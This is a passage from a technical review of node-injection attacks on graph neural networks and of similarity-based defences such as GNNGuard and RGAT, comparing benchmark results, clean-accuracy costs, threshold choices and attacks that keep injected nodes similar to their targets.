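Here $p_u$ is the surrogate model's confidence in the node's label, $d_u$ is the node's number of links and $b$ is the maximum number of edges per false node. With $b = 20$ and equal confidence, a node with two links scores almost four times as high as a node with twenty. The attack therefore connects its false nodes to nodes that have few links and whose labels the surrogate model is unsure of.

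Zheng and colleagues rank defences by a weighted accuracy that gives most weight to the worst result. On Aminer they had six results for each defence, one for each of five attacks and one without an attack, and the lowest received about 67% of the weight. These are the five best models and, for comparison, the undefended graph attention network (GAT), which came tenth. The figures cover all test nodes:

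| Rank | Model | No attack | TDGIA | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GAT with adversarial training | 67.93% | 67.69% | 67.73% |
| 2 | RobustGCN with adversarial training | 65.76% | 63.62% | 63.96% |
| 3 | SGCN with layer normalisation | 66.68% | 62.20% | 63.19% |
| 4 | RobustGCN | 65.85% | 61.99% | 62.80% |
| 5 | GCN with layer normalisation | 66.20% | 60.38% | 62.18% |
| 10 | GAT | 68.02% | 56.63% | 59.37% |

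In adversarial training, the model trains on graphs that already contain attacks. RobustGCN represents each node as a probability distribution instead of a single vector, which is meant to reduce the effect of an attack. SGCN is a simplified GCN. The best model recovers 97% of the accuracy that the undefended GAT loses to TDGIA, although the GAT's result varied by several points between repetitions.

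This ranking omits GNNGuard and GCN-SVD because Aminer is too large for the benchmark's versions of them. On the graphs where GNNGuard ran, Zheng and colleagues describe it as generally more robust than undefended models. They also report that layer normalisation and adversarial training, which work with any GNN, did better than the purpose-built defences. Chen and colleagues' results on the smaller graphs do not fit that ranking.

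### What guards recover from ordinary injections

Chen and colleagues tested 38 models in the benchmark's evasion setting against five injection attacks designed only to cause errors. Each attack optimises the false nodes' features against a three-layer GCN, but the attacks place edges differently. PGD (projected gradient descent, named after how it optimises features) places them at random, MetaGIA and AGIA use gradients, and TDGIA and ATDGIA use vulnerability scores. Chen and colleagues chose the guards' thresholds to work well on both clean data and data attacked with PGD, so these results assume a defender who has already tuned the guard against a similar attack.

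Each entry in their summary table is the maximum over several guards, so the scores in one column can come from different models. These maximums suggest that guards are very effective. On Cora, the best score is 85.74% without an attack, from RGAT, and between 83.07% and 83.61% under the five attacks, from GNNGuard. On Arxiv, the best score falls from 70.77% to 64.49% under TDGIA, the worst case. A more detailed table lists the same score under AGIA.

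The scores for individual guards are more informative than the summary table. GNNGuard scores 83.61% on clean Cora and averages 83.33% under the five attacks, while RGAT drops from 85.74% to an average of 79.58%. On Citeseer, no attack lowers GNNGuard's accuracy by more than 0.1 points, while RGAT loses between about 4 and 6 points. Neither guard combines RGAT's clean accuracy with GNNGuard's robustness, though a defender who relied on the summary table might expect that combination.

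To see where a guard falls short of full recovery, the recovered share can be rewritten as

$$\text{recovered share} = 1 - \frac{\text{clean cost} + \text{accuracy the guarded model loses to the attack}}{\text{accuracy the undefended model loses to the attack}}$$

Chen and colleagues give detailed results for only the 20 most robust models, and the plain GCN is not among them. The GCN's overall average of 36.62% on Cora covers both the five ordinary attacks and attacks that keep false nodes similar to their targets. The latter do somewhat less damage to undefended models, so the GCN's average under the ordinary attacks alone is probably no higher. With 36.62% as the undefended score, GNNGuard recovers about 97% of the lost accuracy and RGAT about 89%, and a lower undefended score would raise both shares. Most of what GNNGuard fails to recover is the 1.4 points of accuracy it loses on clean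 data. The earlier figure of 59% for GNNGuard was lower because it was an average over both kinds of attack.

A GCN with layer normalisation allows a more exact comparison, because Chen and colleagues report each attack's effect on it both with and without GNNGuard. The ranges cover the five attacks:

| Graph and targets | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | Guarded, clean | Guarded, attacked | Recovered share |
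|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, all test nodes | 84.47% | 57.05–70.69% | 79.56% | 79.13–79.74% | 61–82% |
| Citeseer, all test nodes | 74.65% | 32.10–41.76% | 74.25% | 74.21% | 99% |
| Arxiv, all test nodes | 71.38% | 54.46–62.88% | 71.15% | 70.97–71.11% | 96–98% |
| Aminer, 800 nodes | 66.88% | 20.85–38.17% | 60.85% | 46.92–49.81% | 41–60% |

The figures for Arxiv and Aminer probably come from EGNNGuard, which Chen and colleagues say they used in place of GNNGuard on large graphs.

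On Cora, the guard removes nearly all the harm from the attacks, but it recovers a smaller share of the lost accuracy than on Citeseer because adding it to this model lowers accuracy on clean data by 4.9 points. The share is lowest under TDGIA, at 61%, because this attack does the least damage to the undefended model, so the same 4.9-point drop makes up a larger part of the loss.

On Aminer, by contrast, the guard lowers clean accuracy by 6 points, and the guarded model loses another 11 to 14 points to the attacks, so many harmful edges must be getting through. The features also predict the labels poorly on this graph. A features-only classifier gets 32.80% of the 800 targets right, against 52.49% on Arxiv. A guard that compares features therefore has less information to use, but the guarded model is still much more accurate than both the features-only classifier and the undefended GCN. Chen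 and colleagues report clean accuracy on the same 800 nodes, so these shares avoid the problem in Zhang and Zitnik's targeted results.

On Computers, the co-purchase graph, PGD lowers the accuracy of GNNGuard without layer normalisation from 91.55% to 84.91%, less than one point above the features-only classifier's 84.14%. TDGIA, the strongest attack on Aminer in Zheng and colleagues' ranking, does less harm and leaves GNNGuard at 88.32%. RGAT, by contrast, scores lower under TDGIA (74.66%) than under PGD (79.05%). A defender who tests a guard against only one attack could easily overestimate its robustness.

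These results also conflict with the claim that general methods do better than purpose-built defences. On Cora, a GCN with both layer normalisation and adversarial training scores between 69.25% and 79.31% under the five attacks, well below GNNGuard. Chen and colleagues used a different training method and tuned the guards' thresholds, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Why ordinary injections are easy to filter

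An injected node is most harmful when its features push the model away from the target's correct label, and those features also make it unlike the target. Suppose there are three classes, and a node's features are 1 in the position of its own class and −0.5 in the other two. A target in the first class then has features (1, −0.5, −0.5). An attacker who starts by imitating a node of the second class might halve that node's features and give the injected node (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25), which has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the target.

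To do more harm, the attacker lowers the first value and raises the other two until they reach the limits of the permitted range. The false node then has features (−0.5, 1, 1), and its similarity to the target falls to −0.82. An attacker who considers only damage has no reason to stop earlier. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real graphs. Injection attacks produced a separate group of nodes much less similar to their neighbours than any in the original graph, while edge modification caused only small shifts.

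Their first theorem, that the best injection attack is at least as harmful as the best edge-modification attack, explains why attackers have this freedom. It applies to a GNN without non-linear steps, whose output after $k$ layers is

$$H^{(k)} = \hat{A}^k X \Theta$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $X$ holds the features and $\Theta$ the learned weights. To match an edge that the modification attack adds between $u$ and $v$, the injector gives the new node $w$ between them the features

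$$X_w = \frac{I^{\text{mod}}_{uv} - I^{\text{inj}}_{uv}}{I^{\text{inj}}_{uw}}\, X_v$$

Each $I$ measures how strongly one node's features influence another node's output in the modified graph ("mod") or the injected one ("inj"). The fraction is at most 1, so $w$ is a scaled-down copy of $v$ and stays within the permitted range. These features give $u$ the same prediction as the modification does. The proof assumes that both attackers choose their best strategy, that the graph has no isolated nodes and that the budget is small compared with the graph.

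Chen and colleagues extend the equivalence to ordinary GNNs, but only on average and assuming that every path through the network is equally likely to be active. The theorem also does not include a defence, so it does not show how much of the damage would remain after filtering.

The second theorem is the one behind fixed thresholds: cutting every edge at or below $s_G$, the lowest similarity between linked nodes in the clean graph, makes injection no more harmful than the modification it started from. The proof needs several more assumptions:

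- the injection attack starts from added edges only and then optimises its features purely for damage;
- the attacker's surrogate is a GNN without non-linear steps, trained on at least one node from every class;
- each node's features encode its label perfectly, as in the three-class example.

The last assumption weakens the result most. With such features, the similarity between two original nodes is 1 if they share a label and −1/(C − 1) if they do not, where C is the number of classes. If the clean graph links any nodes with different labels, $s_G$ takes the lower value and the guard cuts every edge between classes, including the edge a modification attack would add and the injected node's edge to its target. If the clean graph has no such links, $s_G$ is 1 and the guard cuts every edge. In both cases, the theorem compares two attacks that can no longer reach the target directly. It does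 not cover the harder case of real graphs, where papers on different subjects can have similar features and papers on the same subject can have different ones.

Chen and colleagues also say little in the proof about the case where the injected node's similarity to its target is above $s_G$. They call this case unlikely because the attacker could do more damage by lowering the similarity further. That holds for attackers who ignore the guard, but not for those who deliberately keep the similarity high. The proof also covers only the edge between the injected node and its target $u$. The node's other edge leads to $v$, whose features it initially copied, so the guard may keep that edge, which may then affect the prediction for $v$.

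A further result concerns a single false node attached to a single target, again with a GNN without non-linear steps and label-encoding features. To change the target's label, the false node's similarity to it must satisfy

$$\mathrm{sim}(X_u, X_w) \leq -\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d_u}{d_u+1}}\,(\tau + \beta\gamma)$$

Here $\tau$ is the target's similarity to its existing neighbours, $\gamma$ is the margin by which a features-only classifier would label it correctly, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative scaling factors. If this limit is below the similarity of every honest edge, a guard can cut all successful false edges without losing any honest ones. Nodes with clear features and similar neighbours are therefore the easiest to protect. The number of links matters less in this formula, because the square root rises only from 0.71 for a node with one link to 0.98 for a node with twenty.

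Chen and colleagues' experiments used real features and GNNs with non-linear steps, so they do not depend on these assumptions. They provide better evidence than the theorems do that guards stop most ordinary injections on Cora, Citeseer and Arxiv. On Aminer, where features are less predictive of labels, the same attacks still caused large losses in accuracy.

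## Measuring the cost on clean data and setting the threshold

On Cora, GNNGuard did not fully restore the accuracy lost to ordinary injections, and most of the shortfall was accuracy that the guard also lost on the clean graph. Because a guard runs whether or not there is an attack, this loss is always present, while the gains come only during attacks.

### Clean accuracy with and without GNNGuard

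Zhang and Zitnik trained five GNNs on four clean graphs. Each cell shows accuracy without GNNGuard, accuracy with it, and the change in percentage points:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | ogbn-arxiv | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.6 → 81.7 (−0.9) | 72.1 → 71.6 (−0.5) | 66.7 → 68.3 (+1.6) | 68.2 → 68.1 (−0.1) |
| GAT | 82.7 → 82.9 (+0.2) | 71.8 → 71.9 (+0.1) | 66.9 → 67.4 (+0.5) | 71.4 → 71.7 (+0.3) |
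| GIN | 83.1 → 83.2 (+0.1) | 72.5 → 72.6 (+0.1) | 66.1 → 67.1 (+1.0) | 71.9 → 71.6 (−0.3) |
| JK-Net | 83.4 → 82.9 (−0.5) | 72.4 → 72.7 (+0.3) | 67.8 → 68.2 (+0.4) | 72.6 → 73.1 (+0.5) |
| GraphSAINT | 82.1 → 81.9 (−0.2) | 71.6 → 72.1 (+0.5) | 68.3 → 66.9 (−1.4) | 73.9 → 72.7 (−1.2) |

On clean data, the changes in accuracy from adding GNNGuard range from a loss of 1.4 points, for GraphSAINT on ogbn-arxiv, to a gain of 1.6 points, for the GCN on the same graph. Twelve of the twenty changes are gains and eight are losses, and the average is a gain of 0.03 points. Zhang and Zitnik conclude that GNNGuard does not weaken a model when there is no attack.

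Each accuracy is an average over five runs, and Zhang and Zitnik give no standard deviations. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between runs. Their versions of Cora and Citeseer have the same numbers of nodes and edges as Zhang and Zitnik's, and they also train on 10% of the nodes and test on 80%. Over three runs on clean Cora, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.96 points for the GCN and 0.55 points for the guarded model.

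If Zhang and Zitnik's runs varied as much and were independent, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96^2 + 0.55^2}{5}} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

A 95% interval would then extend a little more than one point on either side, so the GCN's loss of 0.9 points on Cora is compatible with no loss or a loss of two points. Five runs are enough to rule out a large loss, such as five points, but not to tell which GNNs lose half a point and which gain it. The twenty comparisons together are better evidence that the average loss in these tests was small, although the five on each graph are not fully independent.

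Zhu and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with the GCN. GNNGuard lowered its accuracy from 83.12% to 80.15% on Cora (3.0 points) and from 75.30% to 72.61% on Citeseer (2.7 points). On Citeseer, the two sets of results differ mostly because of the undefended model. The guarded models score within about a point of each other, but Zhu and colleagues' plain GCN scores three points higher than Zhang and Zitnik's. Zhu and colleagues used 64 hidden units per layer and Zhang and Zitnik used 16, which may partly explain the gap. A guard can appear to lose no accuracy if the undefended model it is compared with could have scored higher.

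Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, object to fixed settings of this kind. For each of five random splits, they chose each model's settings on validation data before measuring its performance on test nodes. They tried 2,187 combinations of settings per split for the GCN and 48 for GNNGuard.

An operator can reduce the noise by training the guarded and undefended models on the same splits and taking the difference in accuracy within each split. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, five splits are enough to estimate the accuracy lost on clean data to within about one point, and thirty are enough to estimate it to within 0.3.

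### Four models compared on Cora

Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on Cora ten times, again without reporting the variation. The attacked figures average over all their injection attacks, including those that keep false nodes similar to their targets:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean cost | Gain under attack | Running time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
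| GCN, undefended | 84.99% | 36.62% | – | – | 5.87 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GNNGuard | 83.58% | 64.96% | 1.41 | 28.34 | 1.76 × 10⁻³ |
| EGNNGuard | 84.45% | 64.27% | 0.54 | 27.65 | 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ |
| RGAT | 85.75% | 66.57% | −0.76 | 29.95 | 6.03 × 10⁻⁵ |

EGNNGuard scores 0.7 points lower than GNNGuard under attack and 0.9 points higher on clean data. With no published variation, neither difference is large enough to show which guard is more accurate.

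RGAT has the best score in both columns, but pruning may not account for all of its gain over the GCN, because RGAT also adds layer normalisation and starts from a graph attention network instead of a GCN. Layer normalisation doesn't obviously explain the higher clean accuracy, since Chen and colleagues' GCN scored slightly lower with it (84.47%) than without it. Separating the effects would require running RGAT without layer normalisation and an ordinary graph attention network with it.

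Chen and colleagues give no unit for the running times, so only the ratios are useful. GNNGuard takes about 30 times as long per epoch as the plain GCN. By these figures, EGNNGuard is about 33 times faster than GNNGuard and RGAT is 29 times faster, although the speed-ups stated in the accompanying text are 20 and 10 times. Either way, the two fixed-threshold guards run at about the speed of an undefended GCN on this graph. GNNGuard is slow because its code compares every pair of nodes, so its disadvantage should grow on larger graphs.

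### How frequent attacks must be

Suppose that a share $p$ of all predictions comes from an attacked graph. Compared with the undefended model, the guard gains $g$ points on those predictions and loses $c$ points, its clean cost, on the rest. It raises average accuracy if $pg > (1-p)c$, which means that $p$ must exceed

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c + g}$$

On Cora, the break-even point for GNNGuard is 1.41 / (1.41 + 28.34), or about 4.7%. For EGNNGuard it is 0.54 / (0.54 + 27.65), or about 1.9%. If attacks affect whole days, GNNGuard raises average accuracy when attacks occur on more than one day in 21, and EGNNGuard does so when they occur on more than one day in 52. RGAT has no break-even point in this comparison because it improves accuracy on clean data.

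The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones in kind and strength. Chen and colleagues gave their attacker a large budget, and a guard has less accuracy to recover when the attacker is weaker. When they added GNNGuard to a GCN with layer normalisation, clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points and accuracy under TDGIA, the least damaging of the five ordinary attacks, rose by about 8.4 points, which gives a break-even frequency of 37%.

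Errors in the estimated accuracy loss on clean data matter almost as much. Using the 3.0-point loss that Zhu and colleagues measured on their version of Cora, with the same gain of 28.34 points, doubles GNNGuard's break-even frequency to about 9.5%.

The formula also weights every wrong label equally. In fraud detection, a mistake an attacker causes may cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs $k$ times as much, $g$ becomes $kg$, and with $k = 10$ GNNGuard's break-even frequency falls from 4.7% to 0.5%.

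Finally, the calculation assumes that the guard does not affect how often attacks occur. If an operator sees no attacks while a guard is running, the guard may be deterring them, and removing it could bring the attackers back. The attack frequency from a period without the guard is a safer guide.

### Why a guard loses accuracy on clean data

Guards cut legitimate edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and some of those edges carry useful information. In an invented example, each paper has three features: how much it uses words typical of neural networks, words typical of theory, and neutral words. A model averages a paper's features with its neighbours', then subtracts the theory average from the neural-network average. If the result is positive, the model labels the paper "neural networks".

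One neural-network paper has features (0, 0.1, 1), so its own text gives a score of −0.1 and the wrong label. It cites a paper with features (0.9, 0, 0.05), and averaging the two gives a score of 0.4 and the correct label. The two papers share almost no words, and their cosine similarity is only 0.06, so a guard with a threshold of 0.1 cuts the edge between them and the model goes back to the wrong label.

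Classifying papers like this one depends most on their neighbours, because their own words are weak evidence of their subject. For the same reason, their words may match their neighbours' poorly, so a similarity guard is likely to cut some of the edges most needed to classify them.

Other edges in the clean graph reduce accuracy. About a fifth of Cora's links join papers on different subjects, and removing one of these can correct a predicted label. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropping a few edges improved accuracy. The cost on clean data is the accuracy lost by removing useful edges minus the accuracy gained by removing harmful ones, so it can be negative.

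An operator can count the predictions the guard spoils and those it repairs by comparing the guarded and unguarded models on each validation node. If the guard spoils 30 correct predictions and repairs 16 wrong ones among 1,000 nodes, the accuracy loss on clean data is (30 − 16) / 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about √46 / 1,000, or 0.7 points, for that pair of trained models. It is worth checking whether most of the 30 spoiled nodes have lost all their edges. If so, a rule that always keeps a node's most similar neighbour might reduce the loss, but it would also guarantee an attacker one edge wherever that neighbour is an injected node.

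### Choosing a threshold

If the threshold is below every similarity in the graph, the guard prunes nothing. The model is then close to the undefended GNN, though the guard may still weight neighbours differently.

A threshold above every similarity cuts all the edges and leaves a features-only classifier, so the accuracy lost on clean data reaches its practical maximum. That maximum is about 9 points on Citeseer, 19 on Arxiv, 23 on Cora and 34 on the chosen Aminer targets, judging by the gap between Chen and colleagues' MLP and their GCN with layer normalisation. A model that loses its edges only after training may do even worse than an MLP, because it was never trained to classify nodes without their neighbours.

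The thresholds that Chen and colleagues tuned with PGD all lie between 0.1 and 0.2:

| Graph | Edges joining the same label | Average similarity of a node to its combined neighbours | Threshold, GNNGuard and EGNNGuard | Threshold, RGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Computers | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Arxiv | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
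| Aminer | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reddit | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The averages do not predict the thresholds. RGAT has a higher one on the two graphs with the greatest feature similarity, while GNNGuard has a higher one on the two with the least. An average over nodes also hides the low end of the distribution, which is where a guard cuts. The similarities of individual edges are more useful, and an operator with a trustworthy clean graph can use them as follows:

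1. Compute the cosine similarity across every edge in the training graph, with exactly the feature scaling that the deployed guard will use.
2. Find the similarities below which 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges fall, and take these as candidate thresholds. Each one then has a known price in honest edges.
3. Where both ends of an edge have training labels, plot same-label and different-label edges separately. A threshold that removes mostly different-label edges should cost little. Check also how many nodes would lose every edge.
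4. Train the guarded model at each candidate threshold, on several splits, and measure its accuracy on validation nodes with and without a simulated injection attack.
5. Choose a threshold from these results, then measure the chosen model once on test nodes, preferably against an attack that played no part in the choice.

If a guard filters at every layer, percentiles of the raw similarities describe only the filtering at the first layer, so the operator should also record how many edges the guard keeps at each layer of the trained model.

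The results of step 4 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Honest edges cut | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 84.9% | 62.0% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 72.0% | 71.5% |
| All edges cut | 100% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

The break-even formula applies to each step up in the threshold. Going from no guard to 0.05 lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by 22, so it is worthwhile if more than about 0.5% of predictions come from attacked graphs. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers clean accuracy by another 0.6 points and raises accuracy under attack by 16, with a break-even frequency of 3.6%. The next step, to 0.20, loses 2.3 points on clean data and adds 2.5 under attack, so it is worthwhile only if almost half of all predictions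 come from attacked graphs. Raising the threshold above 0.20 lowers both accuracies.

An operator who cannot estimate how often attacks occur can instead limit the loss of clean accuracy, for example to one point, and choose the threshold within that limit that gives the best accuracy under attack, which is 0.10 here. Choosing by clean accuracy alone would lead to using no guard in this example. If the training graph already contains false nodes, the measured distribution includes their edges, and a threshold that keeps 95% of the edges may also keep the attacker's.

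### Graphs with low homophily

Similarity is a poor test of an edge when honest nodes often link to dissimilar ones. A reviewer of Zhang and Zitnik's paper objected that GNNGuard would suit only tasks where homophily dominates, and would probably reduce accuracy on others. In reply, Zhang and Zitnik pointed to the version of their guard that compares graphlet counts instead of features. Another reviewer remained unconvinced, because relying on structural similarity also makes an assumption about the graph. This was the main concern in the meta-review, though some reviewers did not think it decisive, since Zhang and Zitnik had stated their assumptions clearly.

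Zhang and Zitnik tested the structural version on artificial graphs where a node's position determines its label, and found a large accuracy gain under attack. They don't report the guarded model's accuracy on clean data, so this version's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. The test also provides little evidence about real graphs where links join dissimilar nodes for other reasons.

Zhu and colleagues later ran the ordinary, feature-based GNNGuard on two real graphs with low homophily. FB100 is a Facebook friendship network with two classes, in which 53% of edges join nodes of the same class, close to what chance would give. Snap is a sample of a patent-citation network with five classes, in which only 13% do. These are the accuracies on all test nodes of the clean graphs:

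| Graph | MLP | GCN | GNNGuard | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 64.55% | 83.12% | 80.15% | 2.97 |
| Citeseer | 67.67% | 75.30% | 72.61% | 2.69 |
| FB100 | 56.56% | 54.20% | 65.66% | −11.46 |
| Snap | 26.25% | 26.68% | 26.51% | 0.17 |

On FB100, GNNGuard is 11.5 points more accurate than the GCN, contrary to the reviewer's prediction of lower accuracy. The GCN is less accurate there than the MLP, so averaging over all neighbours was already hurting it, and a model that reweights them has room to improve. An undefended graph attention network, which also weights its neighbours, scored 61.69%. On Snap, the GCN is less than half a point more accurate than the MLP, so using the graph added almost no accuracy that the guard could lose. The small loss of accuracy on clean Snap data is therefore not a reason to recommend the guard.

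Robustness is a separate matter. Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on target nodes after Nettack had changed as many edges as each target had, with the models training on the altered graph. Their clean figures cover the same targets, so the recovered shares are valid:

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GNNGuard, attacked | Recovered share | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.78% | 18.33% | 58.33% | 62% | 64.44% |
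| Citeseer | 72.78% | 20.56% | 59.44% | 74% | 70.56% |
| FB100 | 56.11% | 0.00% | 0.56% | 1% | 57.78% |
| Snap | 30.56% | 2.22% | 9.44% | 25% | 30.00% |

On FB100, GNNGuard has higher clean accuracy than the MLP but almost no resistance to the attack. The MLP is more accurate on the attacked targets of all four graphs, by 57 points on FB100 but only 6 on Cora.

A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which made one change per target, may partly explain this. Every effective change on Cora and Citeseer increased the mix of true labels in the target's neighbourhood, compared with only half on FB100 and 65% on Snap. In graphs like FB100 and Snap, a harmful edge need not join nodes of different classes, and many legitimate edges do, so harmful and legitimate edges are harder to tell apart. These attacks modified edges, whereas an injector also chooses the features of the nodes it adds. How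 well a guard would detect such nodes on FB100 or Snap has not been tested.

Other designs did better on these graphs. Zhu and colleagues combined the filter from GCN-SVD with GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours'. The combination scored 60.00% on the FB100 targets both before and after the attack. On Snap it scored 26.67% after the attack, still below the MLP.

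Ngo and colleagues found a more extreme failure on Chameleon, a network of 2,277 linked Wikipedia pages. They had chosen GNNGuard's settings by accuracy on clean validation data, but it still cut every edge. Its misclassification rate was 0% under every attack, the best possible score.

That score is an artefact of the measure. Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the model already classified correctly and count how many of those predictions change. Changing edges has no effect on a model that uses none, so its predictions stay the same, however many other nodes it gets wrong. The failure shows up only in the number of edges left after pruning and in the clean accuracy, which should be compared with that of an MLP and an undefended GNN.

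## Why guards fail against injected nodes that resemble their targets

A similarity guard keeps every edge between nodes whose similarity is above a threshold, including edges an attacker added. An attacker can therefore get an injected node past the guard by making it resemble its target. The node only needs to be similar enough to pass the threshold, and the rest of its features can still push the model towards a wrong label.

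### The toy example with a disguised node

In the earlier toy example, the guard removed the edge between the target at (1, 0) and an injected node at (−1, 3), because their cosine similarity was below its threshold of 0. A node at (1, 3) has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the guard keeps it. The table shows the target's margin, which is positive while its label is correct, as the attacker adds more copies of each node:

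| Injected nodes | (−1, 3), plain mean | (−1, 3), guard | (1, 3), plain mean | (1, 3), guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −0.87 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −1.31 | 0.70 | −0.46 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1.65 | 0.70 | −0.65 | −0.04 |

Without a guard, the attacker can change the label by injecting one node at (−1, 3). With the guard, the attacker has to use the milder node at (1, 3) and needs four of them, but can still change the label.

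GNNGuard's weighting is part of the reason the attacker needs more nodes, because it gives the first node at (1, 3) about 8% of the total weight instead of 20%. RGAT takes a plain mean over the neighbours that pass, so the target's label changes at the second such node, just as it does with no guard. The label also changes at the second node with the exponential weights in GRB and AutoGL, where the margin is 0.23 after the first node and −0.11 after the second.

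Raising the threshold to 0.4 would remove the nodes at (1, 3). A node at (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.45, would still pass, but the attacker would need six such nodes. On a real graph, the higher threshold would also remove more legitimate edges.

The permitted range of the features matters too, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. A node at (2, 6) has the same cosine similarity as one at (1, 3) but twice the effect, and two nodes at (2, 6) change the label that the guarded model predicts.

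### An objective that rewards similarity

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). An ordinary injection attack maximises the model's errors, while HAO adds a reward for similarity:

$$\max_{G'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(G')\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{inj}}} h_w, \qquad h_w = \mathrm{sim}\Big(x_w,\ \sum_{j \in N(w)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_w}}\Big)$$

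$G'$ is the attacked graph, which must stay within the budget, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate model's classification loss on the targets. $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $h_w$ is the similarity between an injected node and the combined features of the nodes it links to. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much harm the attacker will give up for similarity, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary attack.

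In the toy example, harm can be measured by how far a node's second coordinate exceeds its first. The node at (−1, 3) has a harm of 4 and a similarity of −0.32, and the node at (1, 3) has a harm of 2 and a similarity of 0.32. The ordinary attack selects (−1, 3), but HAO selects (1, 3) once $\lambda$ is above about 3.2.

Chen and colleagues rejected a strict limit on how far the attack may change the graph's similarities. An attack that optimises only for damage produces edges that all break such a limit, so enforcing it would delete the whole attack.

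The reward compares an injected node with the average of its neighbours, while a guard checks each edge separately. A false paper linked to papers on several subjects may therefore resemble their average but still fail the guard's test on some edges.

### What Theorem 3 shows

Theorem 3 says that adding the similarity reward never makes an attack less harmful to a guarded model:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(G'_{\text{HAO}})\big) \geq \mathcal{L}\big(g(G'_{\text{ordinary}})\big)$$

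Here $g$ is the guarded model from the second theorem, which fixed thresholds are based on. Theorem 3 has the same assumptions as that theorem, including that features encode each node's label perfectly, and also requires $\lambda > 0$.

The proof uses a two-class example in which nodes have features (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the target belongs to the first class, maximising harm pushes the injected node towards (−1, 1), while the reward pushes it back towards (1, −1). Chen and colleagues argue that the optimisation stops where the two balance, which leaves the injected node at least as similar to its target as the ordinary attack would. They infer that the node is more likely to pass the guard and therefore does more harm.

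That inference does not hold for every positive $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the reward makes the injected node look like an ordinary member of the target's own class, and such a neighbour strengthens the correct label. The attacker would then do better with an ordinary attack, even if the guard cut its edges, because the prediction would stay unchanged.

In the two-class case, a node also cannot be both harmful and similar to its target. A neighbour harms a target at (1, −1) only if its second value is greater than its first, which makes its cosine similarity with the target negative. A threshold of 0 would remove every such neighbour.

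With three classes, an injected node can somewhat resemble its target and still favour a wrong class. In the earlier three-class example, the target was at (1, −0.5, −0.5), and an attacker who sought only damage ended at (−0.5, 1, 1), with a cosine of −0.82 to the target. A node at (0.5, 1, −0.5) stays within the same permitted range and has a cosine of about 0.17. It still favours the second class over the first, but by 0.5 instead of 1.5. Experiments would have to show whether real features allow such nodes to do serious damage.

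### Accuracy falls below the features-only floor

Chen and colleagues ran each of their five injection attacks with and without HAO, in the same evasion setting as before. For each graph, this table shows the attack that, once it used HAO, left the lowest accuracy for the best guard without added defences:

| Graph | Attack | Best guard, ordinary version | Best guard, similarity-preserving version | Features-only classifier |
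|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | ATDGIA | 83.07% | 42.18% | 61.75% |
| Citeseer | TDGIA | 74.76% | 60.91% | 65.55% |
| Computers | TDGIA | 88.32% | 74.77% | 84.14% |
| Arxiv | ATDGIA | 66.95% | 45.59% | 52.49% |

On all four graphs, the best of these guards used alone is less accurate than a classifier that ignores the graph. The gap is about 5 points on Citeseer and 20 on Cora. EGNNGuard combined with layer normalisation and adversarial training stays above that classifier under the same attacks. All five weaker attacks push the best guard used alone below the classifier on Cora and Computers, but only two of them do so on Citeseer and Arxiv.

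The best guard is often a different model in the two columns, which hides how far each one falls. These are the scores for GNNGuard and RGAT separately, first under the ordinary attack and then under the similarity-preserving version:

| Graph and attack | GNNGuard | RGAT |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, ATDGIA | 83.07% → 40.46% | 79.91% → 42.18% |
| Citeseer, TDGIA | 74.76% → 26.45% | 70.99% → 60.91% |
| Computers, TDGIA | 88.32% → 68.76% | 74.66% → 74.77% |

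On Citeseer, GNNGuard loses 48 points, rather than the 14 suggested by the first table. RGAT loses only 10, perhaps partly because its threshold was 0.20 and GNNGuard's was 0.10. On Computers, the similarity reward barely changes RGAT's accuracy, which the ordinary attack had already reduced to well below that of the features-only classifier.

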